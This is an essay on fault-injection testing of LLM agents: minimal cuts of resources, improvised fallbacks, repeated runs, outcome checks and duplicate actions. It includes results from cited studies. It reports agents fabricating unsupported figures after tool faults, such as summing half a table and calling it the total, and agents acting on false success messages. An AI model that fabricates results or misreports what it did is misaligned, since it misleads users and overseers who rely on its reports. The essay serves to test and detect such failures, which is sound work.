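*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested this kind of fault on agents that had to file an issue and write a report in GitLab, an application for managing software projects. One fault rejected the first three attempts to change anything, then let later ones through. In an experiment with three models from 2024 and 2025, only seven of 288 runs with this fault reached the correct final state, while all 287 fault-free runs with a known result did. A tester who looked only at the outcome of a failed run would have recorded that the agent had no way around the outage, even though the outage ends after three attempts.

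The simplest search disables each resource for the whole run, so retries can't succeed. The result then applies only to outages that last as long as the task, and the tester can check shorter ones separately.

Calls that change something need more care, because an action can succeed even if the agent never receives confirmation. Suppose the revenue agent has to email its report exactly once. The tester should treat an email service outage and a lost confirmation as separate faults, because the agent needs another way to send the report during an outage but may send a second copy if the email went through and only the confirmation was lost.

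Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded model responses through software that carries out agents' actions. Xu tested 200 pairs in which a crash or a repeated request could cause the same action to happen twice. The three simpler versions of the software each repeated 117 of the actions. The full version, which gave each action a stable identifier so that the receiving system could ignore duplicates, repeated none. When Xu turned off the step that checked what the receiving system had done, none of the 100 actions interrupted after they took effect happened twice, but all of their outcomes remained ambiguous. The outcome check for such a task therefore has to look at the receiving system.

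### Whether delays are enough

Alvaro and Tymon suggest shortening the list of faults by injecting only delays, and only where components meet. They argue that ordinary unit tests can cover explicit errors and corrupted responses, while delays trigger code that rarely runs. They conjecture that this approach would address most bugs in fault tolerance.

The argument is weaker for agents. A model receives text and has no direct measure of time. If H takes ten seconds to respond, the model receives the same figure as usual. If H never responds, either the harness stops waiting and appends a timeout message or the run hangs. Delays therefore mainly test the harness. A unit test also can't cover the model's handling of errors in advance, because the model generates its response to each error during the run.

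*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agent configurations on 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each type. To pass, an agent had to handle the fault honestly but did not always have to finish the task. On average, the agents passed 8.6 of the ten timeout scenarios and 9.4 of the ten API-error scenarios, but only 4.2 to 5.2 of the ten for each type of bad data (outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty). Adding retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from three to ten but barely helped with outdated data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and treat the result as a hypothesis, but it suggests that testing only delays would miss the agents' main weakness.

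In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Runs took 48.1 seconds longer on average, with a median of 13.9. When they delayed a message between two agents instead, the mean increase was 59.2 seconds and the median 6.6. The researchers conclude that the delay cascaded through later steps. But some or all of the extra time may be ordinary variation, since a one-second pause doesn't change anything the models read and the length of a ChatDev run varies anyway. Comparing two sets of undelayed runs would have measured that variation.

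For the revenue search, an endless delay makes a resource unavailable, just as an error does. Injecting only delays would find the same three cuts if the harness reports timeouts and the agent then tries another source. It would miss wrong answers caused by corrupted data and paths that the agent learns about from an error message.

### What current tools can do

Several published tools cover parts of the search. AgentCheck records every tool response in a clean run, then repeats the run with one response changed. It replays the recorded response for calls that match the recording and sends the rest to the real tools, so the agent can try a source it did not use the first time. llmmas-otel, from Seyedghorban and colleagues, records agents' steps, messages, tool calls and model calls. It can disturb all of these except the steps, following rules that the user writes. MCP-Injector, from Iannillo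 and colleagues, sits between an agent and its tools and needs no changes to either.

| Tool | What it records | What it injects | How it chooses faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCheck | Every tool response and the agent's steps | One of 12 fault types, in one response | A prepared scenario or the user's choice |
| llmmas-otel | Workflow phases, agents' steps, messages, tool calls and model calls | Delays, errors, malformed responses, and lost or shortened messages | Rules for particular phases, agents or messages |
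| MCP-Injector | Each intercepted call and each injected fault | Six kinds of fault, each permanent, transient or intermittent | Random draws weighted by reported frequency |

A tester could build much of a search from these tools. MCP-Injector has separate settings for what goes wrong, how long it lasts and which calls it affects, so it could keep a chosen tool unavailable throughout a run. The agent could still reach the same resource another way, so testing the loss of the resource itself would require control of the sandbox. AgentCheck compares clean and faulty runs to show where the agent changed course, but its evaluation did not include several faults at once. llmmas-otel doesn't work out which combinations to try.

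Other projects have different goals. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) defines 15 types of fault for teams of agents and injects them by changing prompts, responses or the routes that messages take. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 traces, with and without faults, for testing whether a program can diagnose what went wrong. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) draws faults at random for each tool step and again for each recovery attempt, so an unavailable tool may work on the next attempt.

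Li, Song and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full method in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, but they start with a failed run by a team of agents. They look for every minimal set of one or two messages whose correction would make the run succeed. They use a dependency graph to rule out messages that could not have affected the result, and to limit the pairs to messages from different agents whose effects meet later in the run. Their program tests single corrections first, then only those pairs in which neither correction worked alone.

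In 24 arithmetic tasks with a small language model, this method found the same sets as an exhaustive search, with an average of 10 model calls instead of 21. Testing one message at a time found none of the cases that needed two corrections. The method depends heavily on a complete graph. In 90 simulated cases, hiding a random 10% of the links reduced the share of fully correct answers from 100% to 55%. A search for cuts would have the same weakness if its lineage missed dependencies. The researchers also planted the errors themselves and had a correct version of every message, which a tester investigating a real failure would not have.

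*Before the Fall* also replays agents' runs, but looks for the earliest point from which failure is more likely than it was at the start. This identifies when a run went wrong, but not which resources were essential to it.

None of these projects starts with an agent's success, calculates the cuts, injects them, and adds each newly discovered path to the formula. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of agent teams, reviews fault injection as background, but it mentions the lineage-driven method only among those for distributed systems and describes the agent tools separately. Xu's November 2026 paper also cites the method only as background, so the full loop still appears to be untried on agents.

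### Tests one fault short of a cut

A confirmed cut is of little use for comparing agents, because every agent should fail to complete the task. Removing one fault from a minimal cut makes it a much better test, since at least one path must then remain. Every remaining path goes through the restored resource; otherwise the full set of faults would not have been a cut.

| Faults | Minimal cut with one fault removed | What the agent must use |
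|---|---|---|
| R | {R, C} | C for the rate |
| D, H | {D, H, F} or {D, H, S} | F and S for the figure |
| D, F | {D, H, F} | H for the figure |
| H, F | {D, H, F} | D for the figure |

These tests differ in difficulty. With H and F disabled, the agent uses D as usual and never encounters the faults. With D and H disabled, its first two attempts fail, and it then has to infer that the file contains the figure and open it with the shell. The hardest tests restore the resource that the agent would try last.

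The tester can make the task harder still by disabling everything outside one support. Disabling D, H and R leaves only {F, S, C}, so the agent has to replace its usual source for both the figure and the rate. Any further fault would leave it no path. Run 6 of the search succeeded with these faults, so the tester already knows the task can be solved.

Knowing the minimal cuts makes failures easier to interpret. If an agent fails after a random set of faults, the tester may not know whether any path remained. But if it fails repeatedly under all but one of the faults in a minimal cut, a path remained and the agent did not find or use it. Zhu and colleagues' tasks also stay solvable, but an agent that loses one tool from a group of three still has two alternatives, while a test one fault short of the cut would leave it one.

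Even a single fault can be difficult for an agent. Across 2,100 runs with injected faults, Kaynar and colleagues found that their four agents' accuracy ranged from 19 to 68%. Newer models may need harder tests. In a later experiment for *AgentFaultBench*, in which the harness also recovered from some faults automatically, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude completed every recoverable task with a known result. When every agent passes, the test can't show which one handles faults best. Injecting all but one of the faults in a cut makes the task harder while still leaving a known way to complete it.

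## Fallbacks that an agent invents during the run

The nine-run search of the revenue task assumed that the agent tries D, H and F for the revenue figure and R and C for the exchange rate, and gives up when either list runs out. A real agent may instead work out the rate from other data or answer from memory, and it may do so in one run but not in the next.

### Designed and improvised fallbacks

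A designed fallback is a path that someone built or listed before the run, while an improvised fallback is one that nobody listed and the agent works out during the run. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that handles the two separately. When a tool fails, its router computes another route through a graph of the tools without calling a language model. It calls the model only when no route is left, for instance when a customer wants a refund and every payment provider is down. The model then has to propose a lesser goal. The paper argues that nobody can code this step in advance, because the possible goals depend on the situation.

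A tester could find all the designed fallbacks in such a graph and write their clauses before the first run, but could find improvised fallbacks only once an agent used them. The same step can be either kind. For example, opening F is a designed fallback if the agent's instructions mention the file, and an improvised one if the agent found it in a directory listing.

The "no bugs" guarantee assumes that the set of paths is bounded, that runs are repeatable, and that extra faults never help. When an agent improvises fallbacks, all three assumptions are in doubt.

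### A path that nobody listed

Suppose the tester disables R and C, which the nine-run search confirmed as a cut. This time the agent searches D for anything that mentions euros and finds invoices that list each amount in both currencies. One shows $5,000 and €4,600, so the rate is 4,600 / 5,000, or 0.92. The agent converts the revenue figure and reports the correct answer, having used only D.

The tester adds the clause (D). Disabling R and C does not satisfy this clause, so the cut {R, C} grows to {D, R, C}. The cuts {D, H, F} and {D, H, S} already contain D and stay the same. The search now takes ten runs instead of nine, and the smallest number of faults that stops the agent rises from two to three. The tester could not have learned about the invoices from earlier runs, because the agent had no reason to look for them while R or C worked.

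Netflix didn't know its fallback paths in advance either. Alvaro and colleagues discovered each one when an experiment failed to break a request, and a tester can do the same with an agent. The search must also end, because six fault variables allow only 64 fault sets and no set needs to be tested twice. A failed run confirms the set as a cut, and a successful run adds a clause that the set does not satisfy.

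So the premise holds for any fixed list of resources, however inventive the agent is. But an agent can add to the list in any run, whereas at Netflix a new fallback arrived when an engineer released new code. If the agent has a browser, for example, it might look up the rate on a public website. The tester has no variable for that website, and can either add one, which doubles the number of possible fault sets, or treat the website as always available.

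A closed sandbox keeps the list short, but it may make the agent look more fragile than it is. For example, {D, R, C} could be a cut in a sandbox with no internet connection but not in the company's real environment, where the agent can reach the website.

### Answers from the model's memory

With R and C disabled, the agent might also have remembered the rate. The trace could look much the same, since in both cases the agent gets its revenue figure from D. The tester can tell the two explanations apart by disabling D as well. If H returns only a total and the agent still succeeds, the rate came from memory or from another source the tester overlooked.

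Each thing that the agent can recall removes resources from the supports.

| What the agent can do | Smallest supports | Minimal cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the listed sources | {D, R}, {D, C}, {H, R}, {H, C}, {F, S, R}, {F, S, C} | {R, C}, {D, H, F}, {D, H, S} |
| Also infer the rate from invoices in D | {D}, {H, R}, {H, C}, {F, S, R}, {F, S, C} | {D, R, C}, {D, H, F}, {D, H, S} |
| Recall the rate | {D}, {H}, {F, S} | {D, H, F}, {D, H, S} |
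| Recall the rate and the revenue | The empty set | None |

The last row is possible if the company publishes its results and the model saw them in training. The agent then needs no tool, so no fault can break this support and its clause is empty. An empty clause is always false, and so is any formula that contains it. The solver therefore finds no cut, and the search reports the outcome as unbreakable.

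Agents sometimes answer this way. Iannillo and colleagues gave agents 25 tasks and injected faults into their tools. In a unit-conversion task, one agent computed every conversion from memory. It made no tool call, so no fault could affect it, and a judge model gave it 9.3 out of 10 for completing the task. In another run, the tools for listing academic conferences refused access. The agent concluded in its reasoning that it had to rely on its own knowledge, and its answer scored 9.4.

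The researchers counted a run as bypassing the tools if the judge rated the answer as reasonably good but the tool use as very poor. This happened in 27 of 450 runs with faults, 17 of which made no tool call. It also happened in 21 and 16 of 450 runs in two fault-free conditions, so faults were not the main cause. A search could therefore encounter an empty clause in its first run, before the tester injects any faults.

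"Unbreakable" may be the right verdict for unit conversion, because a model that knows the conversion factors doesn't depend on the tool. For the revenue task, the same verdict would depend on a remembered rate that happened to be right on the day of the test. The tester could forbid answers from memory, as Zhu and colleagues did by telling their agents never to substitute internal knowledge for a tool result, but an agent may ignore that instruction.

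A more dependable remedy is to use values that no model can have memorised. The tester could set the sandbox's exchange rate to 0.8137 and check the answer against that, so an agent that recalls 0.92 fails. The invoices in D have to use the invented rate too, or the tester will have broken that path as well. In effect, the tester disables memory as a resource in every run, so the search measures how much the agent depends on its tools but no longer shows whether it could have succeeded from memory in real use.

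### When the same faults give different results

The loop classifies each fault set as either a cut or not a cut, but {R, C} fits neither category if the agent finds the invoices in some runs and overlooks them in others.

Agents' results vary even without faults. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software problems. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then used different strategies. Success rates varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

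Newer agents can be much steadier. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on each of 50 computer-use tasks. The agent fully succeeded in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four of the five on two tasks, and never on the other six. The pass-or-fail result was therefore the same in every run for 48 of the 50 tasks.

An agent that is usually consistent between runs may still improvise a fallback in some runs and not in others. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 trying to improve scientific machine-learning models. Gains from ordinary engineering were fairly consistent between runs. On one problem, the gain depended on a non-obvious reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of four runs. The study did not inject faults, so this is only an analogy, but inferring an exchange rate from invoices is more like finding that reformulation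 than like doing routine work.

The tester should therefore replace "cut or not" with a probability. Let p(X) be the probability that the agent succeeds when the tester injects the fault set X. A strict cut has p(X) = 0, which no number of failed runs can prove. Failed runs can only put a ceiling on p(X). If the true success rate is p, the chance that all of *n* independent runs fail is (1 − p)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

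p = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failed runs, with no successes | Success rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time could still fail ten times in a row, so ten straight failures are not conclusive. Published fault tests often use far fewer runs. Gupta ran each configuration twice, which can be enough to estimate an average over many tasks but provides little evidence about whether a particular fault set stops a particular task.

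The tester needs 59 runs to confirm each cut that the search proposes, so the revenue task's three cuts take 177 runs. Fault sets that the agent survives need fewer runs, because the tester can stop at the first success. If the agent succeeds in 60% of runs whenever a listed path remains, finding the six supports takes about ten runs on average. The whole search then takes about 187 runs instead of nine. To be 95% confident that all three ceilings hold at once, the tester needs 80 failed runs per cut, or about 250 runs for the whole search.

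Stopping at the first success can hide a fault set that stops the agent in most runs. Suppose the agent thinks of the invoices in 30% of runs. A tester who runs {R, C} once will record a cut 70% of the time and a new path 30% of the time. A tester who repeats the run until it succeeds will almost certainly record the path and drop {R, C} from the search. It is more useful to measure the success rate. A tester could then call a fault set a cut if the rate is below 5%, tolerated if it is above 90%, and unreliable in between. Netflix's rule that more than 75% of requests must fail was a similar threshold, but with only two categories.

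A tester can defend the original premise by arguing that a resettable sandbox at least makes repeated runs fair comparisons. Many sandboxes can also run at once. Samples of about this size are practical, since *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes 52 runs of one coding task for each pairing it compares.

The model can be repeatable too. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, ran open models on a deterministic inference engine, a program that produces the same text every time it receives the same request. In the checks for their second study, all 630 reruns of synthetic conversations and all 36 reruns based on real coding sessions matched the originals exactly.

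With such an engine, a tester can apply the original loop without any statistics, but the result covers only the exact wording tested. Running the same request 59 times provides no more evidence than running it once, and a slightly different request might lead the agent to the invoices. To learn how the agent behaves in general, the tester has to vary the wording of the task or let the model sample its output, and the table of sample sizes applies again. Woo and colleagues did not test sampled output.

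### When an extra fault helps

The premise that extra faults never help fails when data is corrupted. In the earlier example, an outdated total from H misled the agent, and an outage of H would have prevented that. The same problem can occur even when a support is intact. If D returns a total that lacks the last month, the agent notices nothing wrong and never turns to H, even though {H, R} still works. If D also went down, the agent would get an error and take the correct total from H. This example assumes that the agent recovers from a visible error and misses a silent one, which is consistent with measurements by Zhu and colleagues. Even after a warning that tools might fail, their agents recovered from 38% of persistent visible faults on average and from about 18% of persistent silent ones.

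The tester can handle this case by searching for outages and corrupted data separately, and by never assuming that a working alternative protects the agent from a wrong result.

An extra fault in a different tool might also help, by making the agent suspicious. Suppose D returns the incomplete total and R returns an error. The error might lead the agent to check D's figure against H and notice that they differ. No published experiment appears to test this directly.

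The nearest evidence comes from ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. They ran its faulty tasks with a standard prompt and again with a hint that tools may fail or return unexpected data. The hint also instructs the agent to consider whether each result is coherent, and to stop and explain if no approach works. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed without and with the hint. If a fault is persistent and the task has no alternative path, stopping counts as success.

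| Model | No fault | Visible, transient | Visible, persistent | Silent, transient | Silent, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 60.00 → 66.25 | 32.50 → 37.00 | 8.00 → 14.75 | 8.50 → 17.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 68.00 → 71.25 | 34.75 → 46.75 | 12.00 → 25.50 | 9.75 → 19.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 49.00 → 75.50 | 27.00 → 39.50 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.00 → 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.25 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 30.00 → 42.50 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.00 → 34.00 |

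A warning can make some agents notice corrupted results they would otherwise accept. With the warning, Gemini's success rate on transient silent faults rose more than sixfold, but MiniMax-M2.7's did not improve (9.50% without the warning and 9.25% with it). The warning is also a much stronger signal than an error from an unrelated tool, because it describes what to look for.

Iannillo and colleagues provide more weak evidence. Among completed runs with at least one fault, each additional fault was associated with a score 0.06 points higher on a ten-point scale, which could be due to chance. The comparison can't show that faults help, because agents that make more tool calls encounter more faults and also gather more material for an answer.

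A direct test would need four conditions: no faults, the corrupted total alone, the rate error alone, and both together. If the rate error raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, about 80 runs per condition would usually be enough to detect the increase. The rate error might instead lower the success rate by distracting the agent or using up its turns.

For outages alone, the premise is safer than these cases suggest. A fault can change the agent's behaviour only if the agent encounters it. The agent in the nine-run search always tries its sources in the same order, so if the tester disables H while D works, the agent reads what it would have read with no fault. In the revenue task, 39 fault sets leave a path, and under each one this agent would read the same things as in one of the six runs it survived. Those six runs cover all 39 sets without any assumption about extra faults. The argument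 fails if the agent changes its order from run to run, or if it can see a fault without calling the faulty tool, for example on a status page.

### Paths that exist but go unused

The search can also go wrong because the agent improvises too little and fails to take a path that is available, or even listed. ToolMaze measures this well because Zhu and colleagues know every path through each task.

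A language model assembled 270 simulated tools into graphs, in which each tool's output feeds later tools. A program then enumerated the valid paths, and a model wrote the user's request only after that. The 400 tasks are split evenly into four levels. Tasks at the lowest level have only one path. At the next level, one step has a substitute, which may be a single tool or a short series. The third level offers a choice between two different series of tools. The highest level combines several such choices and averages six paths per task.

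The injector puts the fault in whichever alternative the agent calls first and leaves the rest of that group alone. An agent therefore can't avoid the fault by luck, and at the second and third levels a working path always remains. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks at each of these two levels each of five models completed, without a fault and with a persistent visible one. All the agents had the standard prompt.

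| Model | One step has a substitute: no fault | With fault | Choice between series of tools: no fault | With fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 69 | 51 | 57 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42 | 39 | 36 | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 77 | 67 | 79 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74 | 68 | 74 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 55 | 79 | 23 |

Both levels average two paths per task, so the number of alternatives doesn't explain the difference. Agents could often replace one step, but when they had to abandon a series of tools and start another, every model completed at most about half as many tasks as it did without faults. In one weather-alert task, an unsuccessful agent stayed with the failed tool and never tried the other branch. The hint helped only partly. At the harder level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 23 to 35 completed tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 38 to 41.

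Zhu and colleagues also compared the six open-weight models by size. For every tenfold increase in the number of parameters, success without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points, while the rate of recovery from faults rose by only 4.88. This is weak evidence for an effect of size, because the six models come from several developers and also differ in training. Iannillo and colleagues compared two sizes of one model family, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and found no detectable difference in the share of its fault-free score that each model kept under faults. However, their margin of error was wide enough that either model could have a modest advantage.

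The ToolMaze paper, from June 2026, also tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B, which are not in the two tables. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, have come out since and may recover much more often. The scores are useful here mainly because they show that an agent can fail to use a path that exists.

ToolMaze cannot find the cuts, because its injector never disables two alternatives in the same group at once. In the revenue task, it could disable D or H but not both, so its tests would never show that an agent without both D and H depends on the shell. Likewise, it could test {R} or {C} but not {R, C}.

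A fault search on an agent therefore has to distinguish cuts of the environment, which remove every path and so stop any agent, from cuts of the agent, which remove every path that this agent would take and may be smaller. If an agent never tries to open F, then {D, H} stops it, although the environment's cuts are {D, H, F} and {D, H, S}. When an agent keeps failing under {D, H}, the tester can follow the path through F with a script, or tell the agent about the file, to check whether that path works. If either succeeds, a better agent or prompt could fix the weakness; otherwise, the company may need another data source.

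### When learned supports go stale

The supports depend partly on the agent, so they can change even when its environment doesn't. A new model may find the invoices every time, or may never open F. A few sentences in the prompt can have a similar effect. With the hint in ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate across all levels rose from 27% to 39.5% when the fault was persistent and visible.

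The harness also matters. Iannillo and colleagues ran the same two models in three agent frameworks and recorded what each agent did immediately after a faulty tool call.

| Framework | Calls a different tool | Repeats the same tool | Stops calling tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPBench | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

MCPBench prompts the model for a new plan after every round, while the other two end the run as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call. A team that moves its agent from MCPBench to either of the others could lose fallbacks that its tests had confirmed, even if the model and tools stay the same. But the frameworks differ in many ways, so the table doesn't isolate the cause.

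Woo and colleagues tested a much smaller change, keeping the text of an error the same and varying where it appeared in the conversation. In one version, the error stayed in the tool's result, where a harness normally puts it. In another, they deleted the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's message. In a third, they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it. Both notes also included a sentence of advice, such as that the fault was temporary or that retrying could not help.

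When the error could not be fixed, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped calling tools in 95% of cases with the ordinary form. It stopped in only 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and in 100% when the note followed it. The two notes had identical wording, so the difference came from their position and whether the failed call was still visible. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B reacted just as strongly. Across the remaining models, the two notes gave almost the same results on average, so a tester can't assume that a harness change that is safe for one model is safe for another.

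The added note also helped with faults that a retry can fix. On ToolMaze's transient visible faults, Qwen3-8B passed 3% of tasks with the ordinary harness and 43% when the engine added the note. A search would have recorded most of these faults as cuts with the ordinary harness, but many of them as harmless with the modified one.

A tester should therefore store each support with the versions of the model, prompt, harness and tools that produced it, and recheck it when any of them changes. To recheck a support, the tester disables everything outside it, so the agent must use that support or find something new. Rechecking the six listed supports and three cuts of the revenue task takes nine fault sets, as many as the original search, and each needs repeated runs. The tester should start with the cuts after moving to a stronger model, which may find a way around them, and with the supports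 after moving to a cheaper model or a shorter prompt.

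## What counts as success when a fallback is taken

To run a fault search, the tester must also be able to tell after every run whether the agent succeeded. Netflix used reports from users' devices about whether the app was working. Agents need a stricter check because they can nearly always produce an answer of the right form, no matter what has failed.

### How a loose check hides a cut

Suppose the tester disables both sources of the exchange rate, R and C, and the sandbox contains no invoices that reveal it. The agent gets $1,840,000 from the sales database (D), guesses a rate of 0.95 and reports €1,748,000. The correct figure is €1,692,800. If the check only requires a plausible amount in euros, this run passes. The trace shows that the agent used D, so the tester adds the clause (D), and {R, C} is no longer a cut.

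The error recurs when the tester disables D as well. The agent takes the total from the sales web service (H) and guesses the exchange rate again, which adds the clause (H). The same happens with the exported file. The search ends with the cuts {D, H, F} and {D, H, S}, which imply that losing every source of the exchange rate can't stop the agent. If the agent also invents the revenue figure, the search finds no cuts.

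A check can be too strict as well. If it accepted only reports that used R, the agent would appear to fail whenever R was down. The tester would record {R} as a cut and never test {R, C}.

Repeated runs make a loose check more damaging, because a single passing run removes a fault set from the list of cuts. If the check wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, the chance that at least one of 59 failed runs passes is 1 − 0.99^59, or about 45%. With an error rate of 5%, the chance is about 95%. The tester should read the trace of any run that would remove a cut before adding that run's clause.

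### Wrong answers that look like recoveries

Kaynar and colleagues measured how often agents give wrong answers after a fault. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has eight tools, nine types of fault and 30 tasks with known answers. They ran four agents on each task three times under every suitable fault, which gave 2,100 faulted runs. A judge model compared each final answer with the known one. It marked the run as correct, as a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, or as an honest failure if the agent reported a problem or gave no result.

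| Model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered at similar rates, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. So a recovery rate is a poor guide to what an agent does when it fails to recover. Two of the models are old and Haiku is small, so the strongest current agents may recover more often and fabricate less.

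The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a call returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication, the highest rate for any fault. Denied permission led to fabrication in 15.3% of runs and to honest failure in 78.1%. In one task, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the total revenue "across all rows", but the correct total was $48,750. The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the call had returned nothing the fault could degrade.

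The researchers kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned, to separate the effect of a fault's content from that of its location. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

They also counted how often agents repeated a call that had visibly failed because of a persistent fault.

| Repeats of the failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
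|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

A call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail, so runs with that fault mostly fall in the table's top row and raise its fabrication rate. The table therefore doesn't show that retrying makes agents fabricate less. Among runs where the tool refused access, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15% however often the agent retried. The table fits the researchers' explanation, silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts damaged data at first sight and builds its answer on it. When the fault damaged the data without causing an error, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

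### Checking an answer against the tools' output

A program can detect many fabrications because they contain a number that no tool returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that extracts the main values from the agent's answer and flags the answer if none of them appears in any tool result. For sums, averages and counts, it recalculates the value from the rows the agent retrieved. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one in the task. The agent may revise a flagged answer once.

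With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor also advised agents during the run once an error appeared, so the answer check may not account for the whole gain. An earlier version simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The 32,000 in the example is the sum of the rows the agent received, so comparing it with the tool results reveals nothing wrong. The recalculation also rejected some correct answers when the task asked for a derived value such as a converted total, as the revenue task does.

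A tester knows the right answer and can compare the agent's report with it, which a monitor for an agent in real use cannot do. This comparison is also easier to automate than a diagnosis of the agent's behaviour. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two judge models to sort runs into detailed categories such as retry loops and drift, the judges agreed on 67% of the runs. They agreed on 94% when the categories were the three outcomes in the table of models.

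A correct answer may not show that a path exists. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* removed tools that its tasks required, and agents sometimes produced the expected output anyway. The paper examined 100 such cases, and in 91 of them the agent had called none of the required tools. One possible explanation is that the models had seen the public test data in training. A check of the answer alone would pass all of these runs, so the tester should also confirm that the agent obtained each necessary fact from somewhere in the sandbox.

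### What the agent had seen when it went wrong

Suppose D returns an incomplete total and the agent reports it. In one run, the agent queries no other source. In another, it queries H, sees a different total and reports D's figure anyway. Both runs fail the outcome check, but they need different repairs. Telling the agent to compare sources might fix the first problem but wouldn't help with the second.

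*SSCBench* measures this difference in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, using 1,191 faulted runs by five agent configurations. One of its faults blocks a change to a flight reservation but still returns a success message. The agent can detect this by rereading the reservation. In *SSCBench*, an agent adopts the fault if it treats the false information as true in a message or an action.

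In the main analysis of this fault, agents adopted it in 101 of 141 runs. The table shows whether and when they saw evidence that contradicted the success message.

| Contradicting evidence | Adopted runs |
|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the false fact | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The evidence arrived in 44 of the adopted runs, but early enough to prevent the error in only 17. All 101 runs show that a false success message can mislead an agent, but only those 17 show an agent relying on the message after seeing evidence against it.

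The configurations also differed greatly. In all 29 of its runs, GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before any use of the false fact, and it adopted the fault once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the reservation in 30 runs and adopted the fault every time. Because DeepSeek did not check, its runs do not show how it would have handled the evidence.

Whether agents checked could depend on a small feature of the interface. In a paired experiment, researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back. The number of runs in which they read it back fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. A change to the interface can therefore turn a silent fault into a cut for an agent, even with every data source still in place.

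It also matters when the tester checks the outcome. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence arrived late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end. A tester who checks only the closing message could pass such a run even though the agent had already acted on the error. If the revenue agent emails the wrong total to the finance department and then corrects itself in its last message, the department still has the wrong total.

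### Actions that happen twice

An agent can also give a correct answer but do damage in the process, for example by emailing the revenue report twice because the first confirmation was lost. It is no safer for the agent to assume that the first email was sent, because it may not have been.

In Xu's crash and replay tests, the full runtime, which gives each action a stable identifier, avoided the repeated actions that the three simpler ones produced. Those tests did not include lost replies, so in a separate experiment Xu ran each version of the runtime through 100 trials in which the receiving system carried out an action and the reply was then lost or delayed.

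| Action | Trials | Repeated by each simpler runtime | Repeated by the full runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an alert | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Create or update a ticket | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Move a case to its next state | 34 | 0 | 0 |

The simpler runtimes also sent the third kind of action twice, but the receiving system rejected the second request because the case was no longer in the required starting state. So the tester can't tell from the agent's calls alone whether an action took effect twice.

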